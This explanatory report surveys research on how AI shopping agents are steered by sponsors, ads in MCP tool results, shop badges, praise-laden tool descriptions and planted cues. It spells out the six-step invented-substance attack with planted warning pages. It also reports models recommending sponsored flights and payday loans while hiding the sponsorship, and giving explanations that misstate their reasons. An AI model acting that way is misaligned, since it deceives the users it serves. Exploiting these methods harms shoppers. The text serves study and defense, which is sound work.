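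Even that count depends on which model grades the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 replies to the flight request, and the share of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. The models agreed less on whether a reply hid the sponsorship. Exact percentages in this research are therefore less reliable than large differences between conditions graded by the same model.

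Maier and colleagues reproduced less of the utility model test than they suggest. Their baseline of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 looks close to the 0.86 in the original study by Wu and colleagues, but it is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly affected GPT-3.5 in either study. But raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased its rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while Wu and colleagues found that wealth had almost no effect on the same model.

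### Whether the models put the company first

The travel blog article View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* compared the models in the original study to bad travel agents. The comparison implies that they put the company's interest before the customer's. The argument for this can be set out in steps:

1. Apart from the price, the two flights are equally good for the user.
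2. Recommending the expensive one therefore harms the user and benefits the company.
3. The system prompt left the model free to recommend either flight.
4. A model that is free to choose, and regularly picks what harms the user and benefits the company, puts the company first.
5. Most of the models regularly picked the sponsored flight.
6. Therefore most of the models put the company first.

Premise 1 simplifies what travelers want, since some would pay extra for a better airline. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used price as the main measure of the user's interest. But they assigned the airlines' roles at random, so each airline was the sponsor in some trials and the cheap alternative in others. Differences in quality therefore can't explain a steady preference for sponsors.

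Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. An employee whose manager says "please prioritize these airlines" will normally take it as an order, and a model that does the same is following instructions, as its developer trained it to. In the trials without reasoning, the model also couldn't recommend the sponsor and mention the cheaper fare, because the prompt told it to suggest a flight and add nothing else.

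Wu and colleagues reply that the wording encourages a sponsored recommendation without enforcing it, so the result shows what a model does by default. Their data support this: Claude and Grok followed the prompt at different rates, and Gemini 3 Pro followed it more often for surgeons than for warehouse workers. These differences would not be expected if the prompt were simply an order. Following orders also cannot excuse the payday loan recommendations, because that instruction allowed promotion only for the user's benefit. A model that recommends a payday lender to someone who has just gambled away their savings has either ignored that condition or badly misjudged whether it was met.

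The user's loss is no smaller when the agent is following an instruction, but the instruction affects who should answer for that loss. Wu and colleagues want to hold accountable both the developers of the models and the websites that write such prompts.

Premise 4 overstates how much the company's income influences the models. An agent trying to raise that income would push a flight harder at a 20% commission than at 1%, but most of the models behaved almost the same at both rates. They seem to defer to the operator's stated preference, and many defer less when the harm to the user looks severe.

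Some of that deference may come from the role the operator assigns. Every system prompt in the flight test gave the model the role of an assistant or service agent on a booking website. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), cited in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), attributes sponsorship bias in recommendations to role assignment. If that is right, an operator could bias an agent's advice partly by telling it that it works for the platform.

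Premise 5 holds for the original 23 models but not for the 12 in the replication. Both studies support a narrower conclusion, that one polite sentence in a system prompt is enough to make many models recommend a much worse deal in a large share of cases.

### What the operator and the user can change

An operator that wants honest advice could try instructing the model to give it. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling models, in the system prompt, to act only in the customer's best interests. Most recommended the sponsor less often, though many still fell well short of always choosing the cheaper flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. The researchers don't explain this result. In the replication, the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

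Maier and colleagues instead added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the operator's instruction in place.

| Request added by the user | Open-weight models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
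| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are rates of sponsored recommendations, and they partly make up for the missing control condition. When users asked the models to disregard the sponsorship, the rate fell to almost zero, so a preference for expensive flights can't have been the main cause. Changing the role alone removed only part of the effect, and for two models the rate barely changed.

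The paper's title overstates the table's importance. The table is part of a request of about thirty tokens that also includes a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule works nearly as well by itself. The rule suits purchases where only price matters. A user who cares about refund terms or legroom would have to write a more complicated one, and would first have to suspect that the agent has a sponsor. The test also gave the model both fares, but if an operator removes a flight from the list, no request from the user can recover it.

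Maier and colleagues expect education and price-comparison services to limit the damage, as flight-search sites did when fares became hard to compare. But comparison services may also earn commissions. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose to remove this conflict of interest with agents that users control themselves. They call for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, and for open standards that let such agents work across services.

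Comparison shopping and better prompts are unlikely to help someone who needs rent money in a few days. In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search that also picks up warnings against such loans. Maier and colleagues estimate the overcount at below 2%, but they read only 30 replies, which is too few to establish so low a figure. They also did not test their four requests on this case, and argue only that a person in distress is in no position to compare offers. They regard safety training by the developer as the only remaining protection. Under the same system prompt, Claude 4.5 Opus advertised study services in a quarter of its replies but almost never recommended the lenders, which is some evidence that a model can have this protection.

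## Advertisements that only the agent reads

An agent may recommend a sponsored product even when its operator has no sponsor. In that case, the advertisement arrives in a tool result, and whoever runs the tool gets the money.

### How an advertisement reaches the agent

An agent shopping for a user who wants a two-person tent might call a product-search tool on an MCP server. In the setup Pouryousef and colleagues describe, the server's owner has already chosen how to earn money from the results. The owner can sell ad placements directly to advertisers, join an ad network that supplies ads from many advertisers, or join an affiliate program, in which a shop pays a commission on sales made through links carrying the owner's identifier.

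The server answers the request with a list of tents. A tentmaker may have paid for the top spot, or the links may carry the server owner's affiliate identifier. The agent's software copies the list into the model's context.

The user normally sees only the model's answer. A model that summarizes a list of twelve tents in two sentences leaves out most of the list, and may leave out the word "sponsored" too. This can happen even when nobody has told the model to hide the label. Models whose operator tells them to favor a sponsor often hide the sponsorship as well. The server's owner also has a motive to leave the label out of the list, since agents tend to avoid items tagged as sponsored.

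A user loses nothing from an affiliate link if an honest search would have put the same tent first. A sponsored placement is more likely to harm the user, because it can push a better tent down the list or off it. But if the agent's owner depends on affiliate commissions, it has a similar reason to leave out shops that don't pay them.

### Disclosure rules that assume a human reader

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to disclose ads clearly and conspicuously. Under its 2015 policy, quoted in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), advertising that isn't identifiable as such is deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent or impartial. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is more specific. Under it, an online platform must label every ad as advertising, name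 the advertiser behind it, and give the main reasons for showing it to this particular person.

Both rules assume that a person sees the ad next to its label, and "conspicuous" means little for text that only software reads. The FTC's test of whether consumers were misled is easier to apply here, because it concerns what the user ends up believing, regardless of which party dropped the label. The DSA's requirement to give a reason is harder to meet, because the server selected the ad to suit the agent's query, but the model then selected the tent from the list. The server can give the reason only for its own choice.

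Enforcement is easier when a few companies place most of the ads. On the web, an ad network or search engine often labels its ads uniformly, while people who put affiliate links in their own videos and posts often omit the disclosure. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore tried to find out who places ads for agents.

### A census of MCP servers

In November 2026, they looked for servers by crawling the places where setting one up leaves a public record: 41 server directories, two large registries of software packages, public logs of website security certificates, and configuration files on GitHub. They also read the documentation of 173 ad networks that target agents.

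A careless call to one of these servers could place an order or bill an advertiser for a click, so the researchers called only tools that were marked read-only or whose names suggested they were. A language model wrote a plausible request for each tool from its description. Usable output came back from 214,186 tools on 79,892 servers.

Keyword searches then flagged possible ads, but also produced many false matches, such as "commission" in "European Commission." Language models checked a large sample of the servers against a written definition that counted an item as an ad only if it showed a sign of payment, such as a sponsored label or an affiliate link.

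The researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%) of the 101,363 servers that answered without credentials. Of these, 226 returned ads during the test, and the other 353 only declared advertising in their server or tool descriptions. A separate estimate, extrapolated from one model's labels, is that 496 of 87,958 servers (0.56%) return ads. Ads were rarer in the packages that people install on their own computers, where the researchers found them in 52 of 122,656.

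Server owners inserted 54.4% of the ads, counting each destination once. Outside services and third-party content accounted for 4.0%, and the researchers could not attribute the remaining 41.7%. Some of the unattributed ads may come from ad networks, since owners' own insertions are the easiest to recognize, but only 10 servers mentioned any of the 173 networks in their metadata. Most owners who placed ads used affiliate links, and only 9 servers added sponsored items. A disclosure standard that only ad networks adopted would therefore miss most of these ads.

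### Ads that change with the query, and labels that do not

To test whether servers tailored their ads to the request, the researchers queried 171 tools on two topics each. They asked about each topic plainly and then with a different intent, usually an intent to buy. They repeated every query five times and compared the responses by Jaccard similarity, the number of ads that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five ads with four in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

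Repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, with a similarity of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the similarity by 0.42, and changing only the intent lowered it by 0.40. A search tool that adds an affiliate identifier to every result would also produce these drops, because different queries find different products, so they do not prove that servers target users the way web advertisers do. The drops are also averages, and the effect of topic varied widely between tools. Changing the topic made no difference to the ads from 45% of the tools, but it replaced almost all the ads from another 29%.

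Among the 100 tools that answered both shopping and general queries, the type of query had no effect on whether an answer carried an explicit disclosure. Across all tools, disclosures were more common in answers to shopping queries (16.4%) than in answers to general ones (7.6%), but only because different tools answered the two types.

Pouryousef and colleagues also checked 6,499 ads for five elements of disclosure drawn from the FTC's and the EU's rules.

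| Element | Share of ads that had it |
|---|---|
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |
| The commercial relationship, such as a commission | 28.7% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |

No ad had all five elements, and 42.2% had none. Ads had the most elements when the server put the disclosure in a structured field, a named entry that a program can find without interpreting prose. Those ads averaged three elements, compared with 1.17 for ads with a label written into the text. Part of that gap arises because using a structured field automatically labels the ad and sets it apart.

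64.9% of the links hid their destination. Most of these led to a redirect on the server owner's site, with a code in place of the shop's name. An agent has to open such a link to learn which shop it is recommending, and opening it may register a click that earns somebody money. For that reason, the researchers opened none of the links. Ordinary ad blocking would not help much, because EasyList, a blocklist for web advertising, matched only 4.5% of the links, and blocking the redirects by site would also block the server's ordinary content.

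### Why the count is a lower bound

Another 159,724 addresses required credentials, so the researchers could not check them for ads. The two largest directories, which together have more than 40,000 listings, block crawlers. The researchers also avoided tools that change anything, so they would have missed an ad that appears only during a booking. The tools they did call received only a few queries, from one location on a few dates.

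The definition of an ad matters more than any of these gaps. If an owner takes a flat fee to rank one tent first and adds neither a label nor an affiliate identifier, the census counts that tent as an ordinary result. The 9.3% share of ads that are labeled is probably too high, because the total leaves out the best-hidden ads.

Nor does the number of servers indicate how often users encounter ads. One popular server may answer more requests than thousands of obscure ones.

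### A label that bypasses the model

In *Advertising in AI systems* (2025), Menghua Wu and Yujia Bao propose a design that fetches ads through a tool call and tags them in the model's input. The tag helps the model recognize an ad, but the model can still leave the tag out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a similar tag that the agent's software can show to the user directly.

Under their proposal, each paid item in an MCP result would carry a sponsored flag, the advertiser's name, the reason it was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The agent's software would display these details beside the item, regardless of what the model wrote. The user looking for a tent might see that the tentmaker paid for first place, that the server chose the ad because the query mentioned camping, and that the link leads to the tentmaker's own shop. The proposal puts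 these details in MCP because it is the only interface all the servers share.

The server's owner would fill in the annotation and could lie. Software could catch some lies by comparing the annotation with the links in the same result, for example when an item declared unpaid has a link containing an affiliate identifier. But this check would not detect a flat fee for first place, an invented reason for showing the ad, or a better tent that the owner had left off the list.

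An annotation also helps only if the user sees it. If an agent buys the tent without showing any options, the user won't see the annotation unless the software includes it in a request for approval. And if the agent's operator shares in the commission, the operator has a reason not to display it.

### Ads in deployed chatbots

OpenAI avoids much of this problem in ChatGPT by keeping the ads it sells away from the model. It began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). A labeled ad normally appears below the answer. According to the company's FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, separate systems run the ads, advertisers cannot alter the answers, and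 ChatGPT has no access by default to the ad a user is viewing.

The conversation influences which ad is chosen. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns. Advertisers describe the conversations they want to appear in and set a maximum bid. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click and says that a relevance-weighted, second-price auction picks the winner.

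In the textbook version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's total score. A $3 bid with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4 and beats a $5 bid with a relevance of 0.4, which scores 2.0. The winner then pays $2.50, because $2.50 × 0.8 gives the same score of 2.0.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Emma Lurie and colleagues audited ChatGPT's ads with 91 simulated accounts. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, or about 3 per 100, and found them clearly separated from the answers. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to a drop of almost two thirds over $50,000. The audit could not determine the cause, and it does not show that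 OpenAI targets poorer people.

Ads that are visually separate from ChatGPT's answers could still influence them. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, found ads on 26% of more than 50,000 commercial prompts, according to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that in 96% of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is consistent with OpenAI's account that ads do not influence answers, but a proper test would also measure how often answers cite the same companies when they are not advertising. SE Ranking also found ads on 29% of healthcare prompts, although OpenAI says it does not place ads near personal health conversations. Both can be true only if OpenAI treats many commercial healthcare questions as separate from personal health.

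In May 2025, Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, according to Maier and colleagues. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that these ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within the summary. The paper found no publicly documented system in use that auctions space inside the generated text itself. Anthropic advertised Claude as ad-free in early 2026, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

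In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an ad, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Even if a company keeps its own ads away from its model, ads from outside servers still enter the context of any assistant that calls those servers.

### Whether users recognize ads in answers

In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its answers, and compared it with a version without ads. Their 179 participants often failed to recognize the ads, even when the answer included a disclosure.

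This result has little bearing on an ad in a box below a ChatGPT answer. It is more relevant to an agent that paraphrases a paid tool result, because the ad again becomes part of the answer. The comparison is imperfect because Tang and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to integrate products subtly, whereas an agent summarizing tents normally has no such instruction. On the other hand, the agent may lack the disclosure that their chatbot offered.

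People seem to dislike the idea of such ads. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and 31 called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable, while 2 called them acceptable. Several worried that they would fail to notice hidden ads. The sample is too small to represent the public, and the survey predates ads in ChatGPT.

Xu and colleagues propose that the model first write an answer without ads. The platform would then insert marked ads between passages, using fixed text it had already screened, so the model could not blend an ad into its advice or invent claims about the product. This requires one company to control both the answer and the ads. An agent's operator does not control the ads in a list of tents from someone else's server, where paid items are already mixed with the rest.

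## Product listings written to steer an agent

A seller that buys no advertising can still influence an agent through its listing. The seller writes the description and sets the price, customers leave ratings, and the shop may add a badge. A low price is a good reason to choose a product, but an agent that gives much weight to poor reasons, such as the word "world-class", will sometimes pass over a better product.

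### A mock shop with shuffled shelves

Real shops rarely offer two products that differ in only one respect. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues therefore built ACES, a mock online shop in which they control everything the agent sees, for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025, last revised in December). The agent has to buy one of eight products of the same kind, such as toothpastes or mousepads. Between trials, the researchers shuffle the products' positions, vary their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly attach three tags, which mark a product as sponsored, as the shop's "overall pick," or as low in stock.

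A poster on the study by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues shows one such shelf, where a $35.97 toothpaste is tagged as sponsored and a $12.96 one as the overall pick. The tags could be swapped in another trial because they are assigned at random. They therefore have no connection to quality, and any steady difference in how often the agent buys tagged products must come from the tags themselves.

The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way of analyzing choices from a list. It gives each product a utility:

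utility = position effect + tag effects + a × ln(price) + b × ln(number of reviews) + c × rating + product effect + random error

The product effect covers the brand and everything else that stays the same between trials. Adding x to a product's utility multiplies the odds that the agent picks it by eˣ. For Claude Sonnet 4, the overall pick tag adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. A product that the agent picks 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With the tag, the odds become 2.89 to 9, so the agent picks it 24.3% of the time.

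The table applies this calculation to three models from 2025, each of which made between 3,756 and 3,953 choices. Every row starts from a product that the agent picks 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Low-stock tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
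| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Overall pick tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The low-stock tag had no statistically detectable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1. All three models favored cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would, but the shop's recommendation also strongly influenced their choices. Under the formula, multiplying the price by e^(tag effect ÷ size of price effect) cancels a tag's benefit. For the overall pick tag, that is a price increase of 65% with GPT-4.1, 92% with Claude and 138% with Gemini. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as likely to buy a $20 mousepad with the tag as the same mousepad for $12 without it.

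The agents may still have chosen reasonably. In a real shop, a recommendation may reflect low return rates or other information not on the page, and the agents could not know that this one was random. But a shop can give the badge to a mousepad it earns more on, and the agent will then accept a much higher price for that mousepad.

### Position on the page

Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner gave only about half of that increase. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset a price increase of about 17%.

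A seller might buy a sponsored placement even though the label makes agents less likely to choose the product, because the better position more than makes up for the label. Moving a product from the corner to the best spot with a sponsored tag raises Claude's purchase rate from 4.5% to about 20%, compared with 22.5% without the tag. An honest label therefore does little to protect the user from the effect of the placement.

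Products near the top still did better when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, so page layout is not the only cause of the position effect. Gemini, however, chose the third position most often. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Telling it to also prioritize price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's badge, but some of the position effect remained.

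In the latest version of their study, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes and colleagues report that sponsored tags still lower a product's chance of being chosen, the shop's recommendation still raises it, and the best position still depends on the model. Agents have become better at simple tasks where one product is clearly best. When no product is, a model update can shift demand from one seller to another. Even models from the same developer differ. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models chose from the same 20 products 1,980 times and never agreed on a favorite.

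A product's position may matter less to agents that reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning. In every model that had shown a disadvantage for middle positions, more reasoning reduced it. An operator that limits reasoning to save money may therefore make its agent easier for sellers to influence.

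Other experiments confirm that agents respond to presentation, but not all tactics designed for people work on them. The MIT Media Lab built ABxLab, software that edits an existing website's code before the agent reads it, and used it to test 17 models in more than 80,000 experiments. Order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges all strongly affected the models' choices. But when Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tried eight common promotional tactics on four models, only ratings worked as consistently as they do on people. Scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects. This gives dishonest sellers a reason to concentrate on faking ratings. Researchers have tested fake reviews and credentials in a simulated restaurant market.

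### What a seller gains by rewriting its description

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could use a language model to make a product more appealing to the buyer's agent. For each kind of product, they ran 200 trials, changing only the positions of the eight products on offer, and recorded how often the agent bought each one. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. A second model, acting as the seller's assistant, received a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and the sales figures of its competitors. It was asked to rewrite the description so that the agent would buy the product more often, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the new description and the same shuffled positions.

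On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and model, but in others the gains were large, including 15.4 points for a toilet paper with Claude, 21.8 for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini.

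A seller can run such a test cheaply, discard the rewrites that fail and keep the one that works, so the large gains are a better guide to the risk than the average. But only one seller rewrote its description in each test, and if all eight did, many of the gains might cancel out. The experiment also measured market share rather than user loss. A clearer description may have helped the agent notice that the mousepad was the right size, which would have helped the user too.

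### Praise for a tool that cannot do the job

It is easier to judge whether wording harms the user when one option is clearly worse. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, created such cases with tools instead of products. An agent often finds its tools in a registry, a directory where providers describe their own tools. An agent that books travel may choose a flight-search tool this way, and that choice determines which flights it sees.

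In each trial of the main study, one of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and two tool descriptions and had to call one of the tools. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and ran every trial with the descriptions in both orders. The praise consisted of superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements by unnamed experts and promises of happy users, and included no checkable facts.

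All four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which the model chose the praised tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A single superlative had about the same effect as a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. Order had an even larger effect when the two descriptions were identical. Both models picked the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, which makes no difference to the user if the tools really are the same.

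Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job, but only when the tool had a numerical limit too small for the task. In those cases, praise raised nano's rate of choosing the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21% in a smaller set of tasks. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had.

The effect varied widely between tasks. With praise, nano chose the inadequate tool in 20% of trials when it had to email 120 people and one tool allowed only three recipients. The rate was 80% when it had to handle a 300-megabyte file and the tools' limits were 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, but nano failed half the time on this task even without praise. Converting units may have made the file task hard, but there were too few tasks to establish this. Travel listings contain many numbers with units, such as baggage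 weights and cancellation deadlines, so the weakness could matter there too.

Earlier experiments by Wang, which used longer and less carefully controlled sales text, found an effect in the same direction in five models. When choosing among five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the one with the sales text every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance. A "sponsored" label reduced the preference by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude's choices.

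Removing the praise worked better. With praise on the inadequate tool, nano picked the adequate one in 49% of trials. This rose to 75% when the registry kept the praise but listed the limits in structured fields, and to 88% when it listed only the fields. Ordinary prose without praise gave 84%, so the fields mainly reduced the effect of the praise on nano. For mini, the fields made no difference while the praise remained. Wang recommends that registries list limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and randomize the order of tools.

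### False cues on an inferior product

Planted cues can also sway stronger models when the best product is only slightly better than the others. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with shopping tasks in which the best product meets every requirement in the user's request, such as brand, material and color, and each alternative misses exactly one. If one product were far better, a capable model would find it whatever the listings contained, and if none were better, there would be no right answer.

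The researchers first measured how often a model found the best product, then added a cue to one of the alternatives and measured again. The cue might be an invented prestigious brand, a claim that more than 10,000 units sold last month, or a flash sale with 90% off and one item left. Some trials used a planted command instead. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro often switched to the inferior product, although they could identify the better one.

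The researchers count every such switch as a failure because they assume that the cue doesn't change the product's value to the user. That assumption is reasonable for a fake brand but doubtful for the flash sale, since many people would accept a different color for 90% off. In the flash sale, the agent has made a mistake only if it should have known that the discount was false.

Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips in total. The models bought what Manic calls an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases, and only Claude Opus never did. If the trips were evenly divided, each model made 684 of them, and the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. Zero purchases in 684 independent trips would put Claude Opus's true rate for this deal below about 0.5%.

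The 37% is less informative than Claude's zero. It is an average over nine models and would change if other models were tested. It also does not distinguish agents that believed the offer from agents that bought the cheapest item without assessing it. A control condition with a genuine offer at the same price would separate the two. If an agent bought the genuine offer as often as the fake one, it was not checking for signs of fraud.

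In another test, the marketing firm Fractl put an invented company next to five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). A model with only those results had little chance of detecting the fake, so the high rates are better evidence of how much recommendations depend on search results than of the models' judgment.

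### A true sentence that sends the agent to planted pages

More careful reading helps against most of the cues above. The attack that Davidson and colleagues published in October 2026 exploits careful reading instead. They call it "on-policy" because the agent does what its developer trained it to do at every step. It looks up what it doesn't know, protects the user from harm and gives a clear recommendation. The attack works as follows:

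1. The seller invents a substance with a name that suits the product. The researchers' example for clothing is "blizyester," which resembles polyester.
2. The seller publishes web pages that link the substance to a serious illness. Nobody else has written about it, so these pages have no competition in search results.
3. The seller adds a true sentence to its listing, stating that the product does not contain the substance.
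4. An agent comparing products for a user meets the unfamiliar word and searches for it.
5. The search returns the planted warning.
6. The agent moves the product with the denial up its ranking and marks down the rivals, whose listings do not mention the substance.

An invented substance would work better than a real one. Models learn in training that mercury is dangerous, and few sellers would have reason to mention it. Models also learn that cotton is harmless, so they would discount a warning about it. Developers can't train a model to dismiss every unfamiliar word, because new materials and medicines appear after its training ends.

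The researchers used 100 each of real beauty products, supplements, job postings and rental listings. In the job postings, the invented item could be a hiring practice instead of a substance. In each trial, the model ranked seven listings, one of which contained the denial, and the researchers recorded how often that listing came in the top two. Chance would put it there 2/7 of the time, or 29%, but they used a better comparison, the same listing's rank without the denial, in the same position and against the same rivals. Five invented concepts, five warnings and ten sets of listings gave 250 trials for each combination of model, category and condition.

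| What the model read | Effect on the listing with the denial |
|---|---|
| The denial alone | Almost none |
| The denial, with the warning in the user's message before the listings | Moved up for nearly every model and category |
| The denial, with the warning in the user's message after the listings | Weaker for most models in at least one category |
| The denial, with the warning as a search result after the listings | Moved up in most categories for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; generally no benefit for GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |

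Only the last condition resembles the attack. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the resistant models had learned to give search results less weight than the user's words. The GPT-5.4 models mostly ignored the denial or treated it as clumsy writing. When they mentioned it, they tended to count it against the product.

In that condition, the researchers supplied both the search and its result. In a separate test, they allowed each model one search to see whether it would look up the invented concept without prompting. Stronger models did so more often than weaker ones from the same developer, and more reasoning generally raised the rate. Both Claude models searched consistently in all categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro also searched often, so the models most easily steered by the warning were also among the most likely to find it. The rates might have been higher with more searches, since a model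 that used its only one on something else might have looked up the concept next.

A model's resistance to one trick is poor evidence that it will resist another. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought the fake deal in Manic's test, but Claude Opus 4.8 was among the most vulnerable here.

The seller risks little by trying, because most models ranked the product about as high as before when the search found nothing. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, which ranked beauty products with the denial lower. A competitor can weaken the attack by copying the sentence, since its own product doesn't contain the substance either. But it would first have to find out why agents had stopped recommending its product.

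The researchers did not publish any pages, so they did not measure how often a real search engine would return the planted warning, though the lack of competing pages makes it plausible that one would. Their warnings were also fairly crude, and capable models sometimes recognized them as part of a test, so a more convincing fake might work better.

### Why the agent does not notice

When asked directly, most of the models could tell that the invented concepts and the warnings were fake, but they almost never raised the possibility of manipulation while ranking products. Claude Opus 4.8 raised it in at most 10% of its explanations after a search. In one case it called the warning fabricated and still moved the product up.

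The explanations were also unreliable in other ways. When a model wrote that the concept had raised or lowered a product's rank, its claim did not match the actual change about 30% of the time. A user who asks the agent why it chose a product may therefore get a reason that played no part in the choice.

An obvious remedy is to tell agents to distrust concepts they do not recognize. To test this, the researchers gave models only the names of invented concepts and of real ones of different ages, and had them rate how real each concept seemed. The scores below give the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen real concept above a randomly chosen invented one. A score of 1 means the model rated every real concept above every invented one, and 0.5 is what random guessing would produce.

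| Model | Real concepts from before 2023 | From 2023 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

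The models flagged the fakes so well because they distrusted unfamiliar names in general, including the names of things that were real but new. An agent that acted on this distrust would ignore a genuine warning about a newly discovered contaminant. But the test used only the name, and an agent can also check who published a warning and whether independent sources confirm it. Davidson and colleagues think such checks would cost too much to run at scale. They may still be worthwhile for an expensive purchase, or whenever a single unfamiliar word has changed the ranking.

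Defenses against prompt injection do not help much either, because most of them target instructions. A filter can search for text that reads like an order, and developers can train the model not to obey orders from web pages. Here the listing contains a true statement and the planted page contains a false one, but neither tells the agent what to do, and the agent decides for itself to prefer the product.

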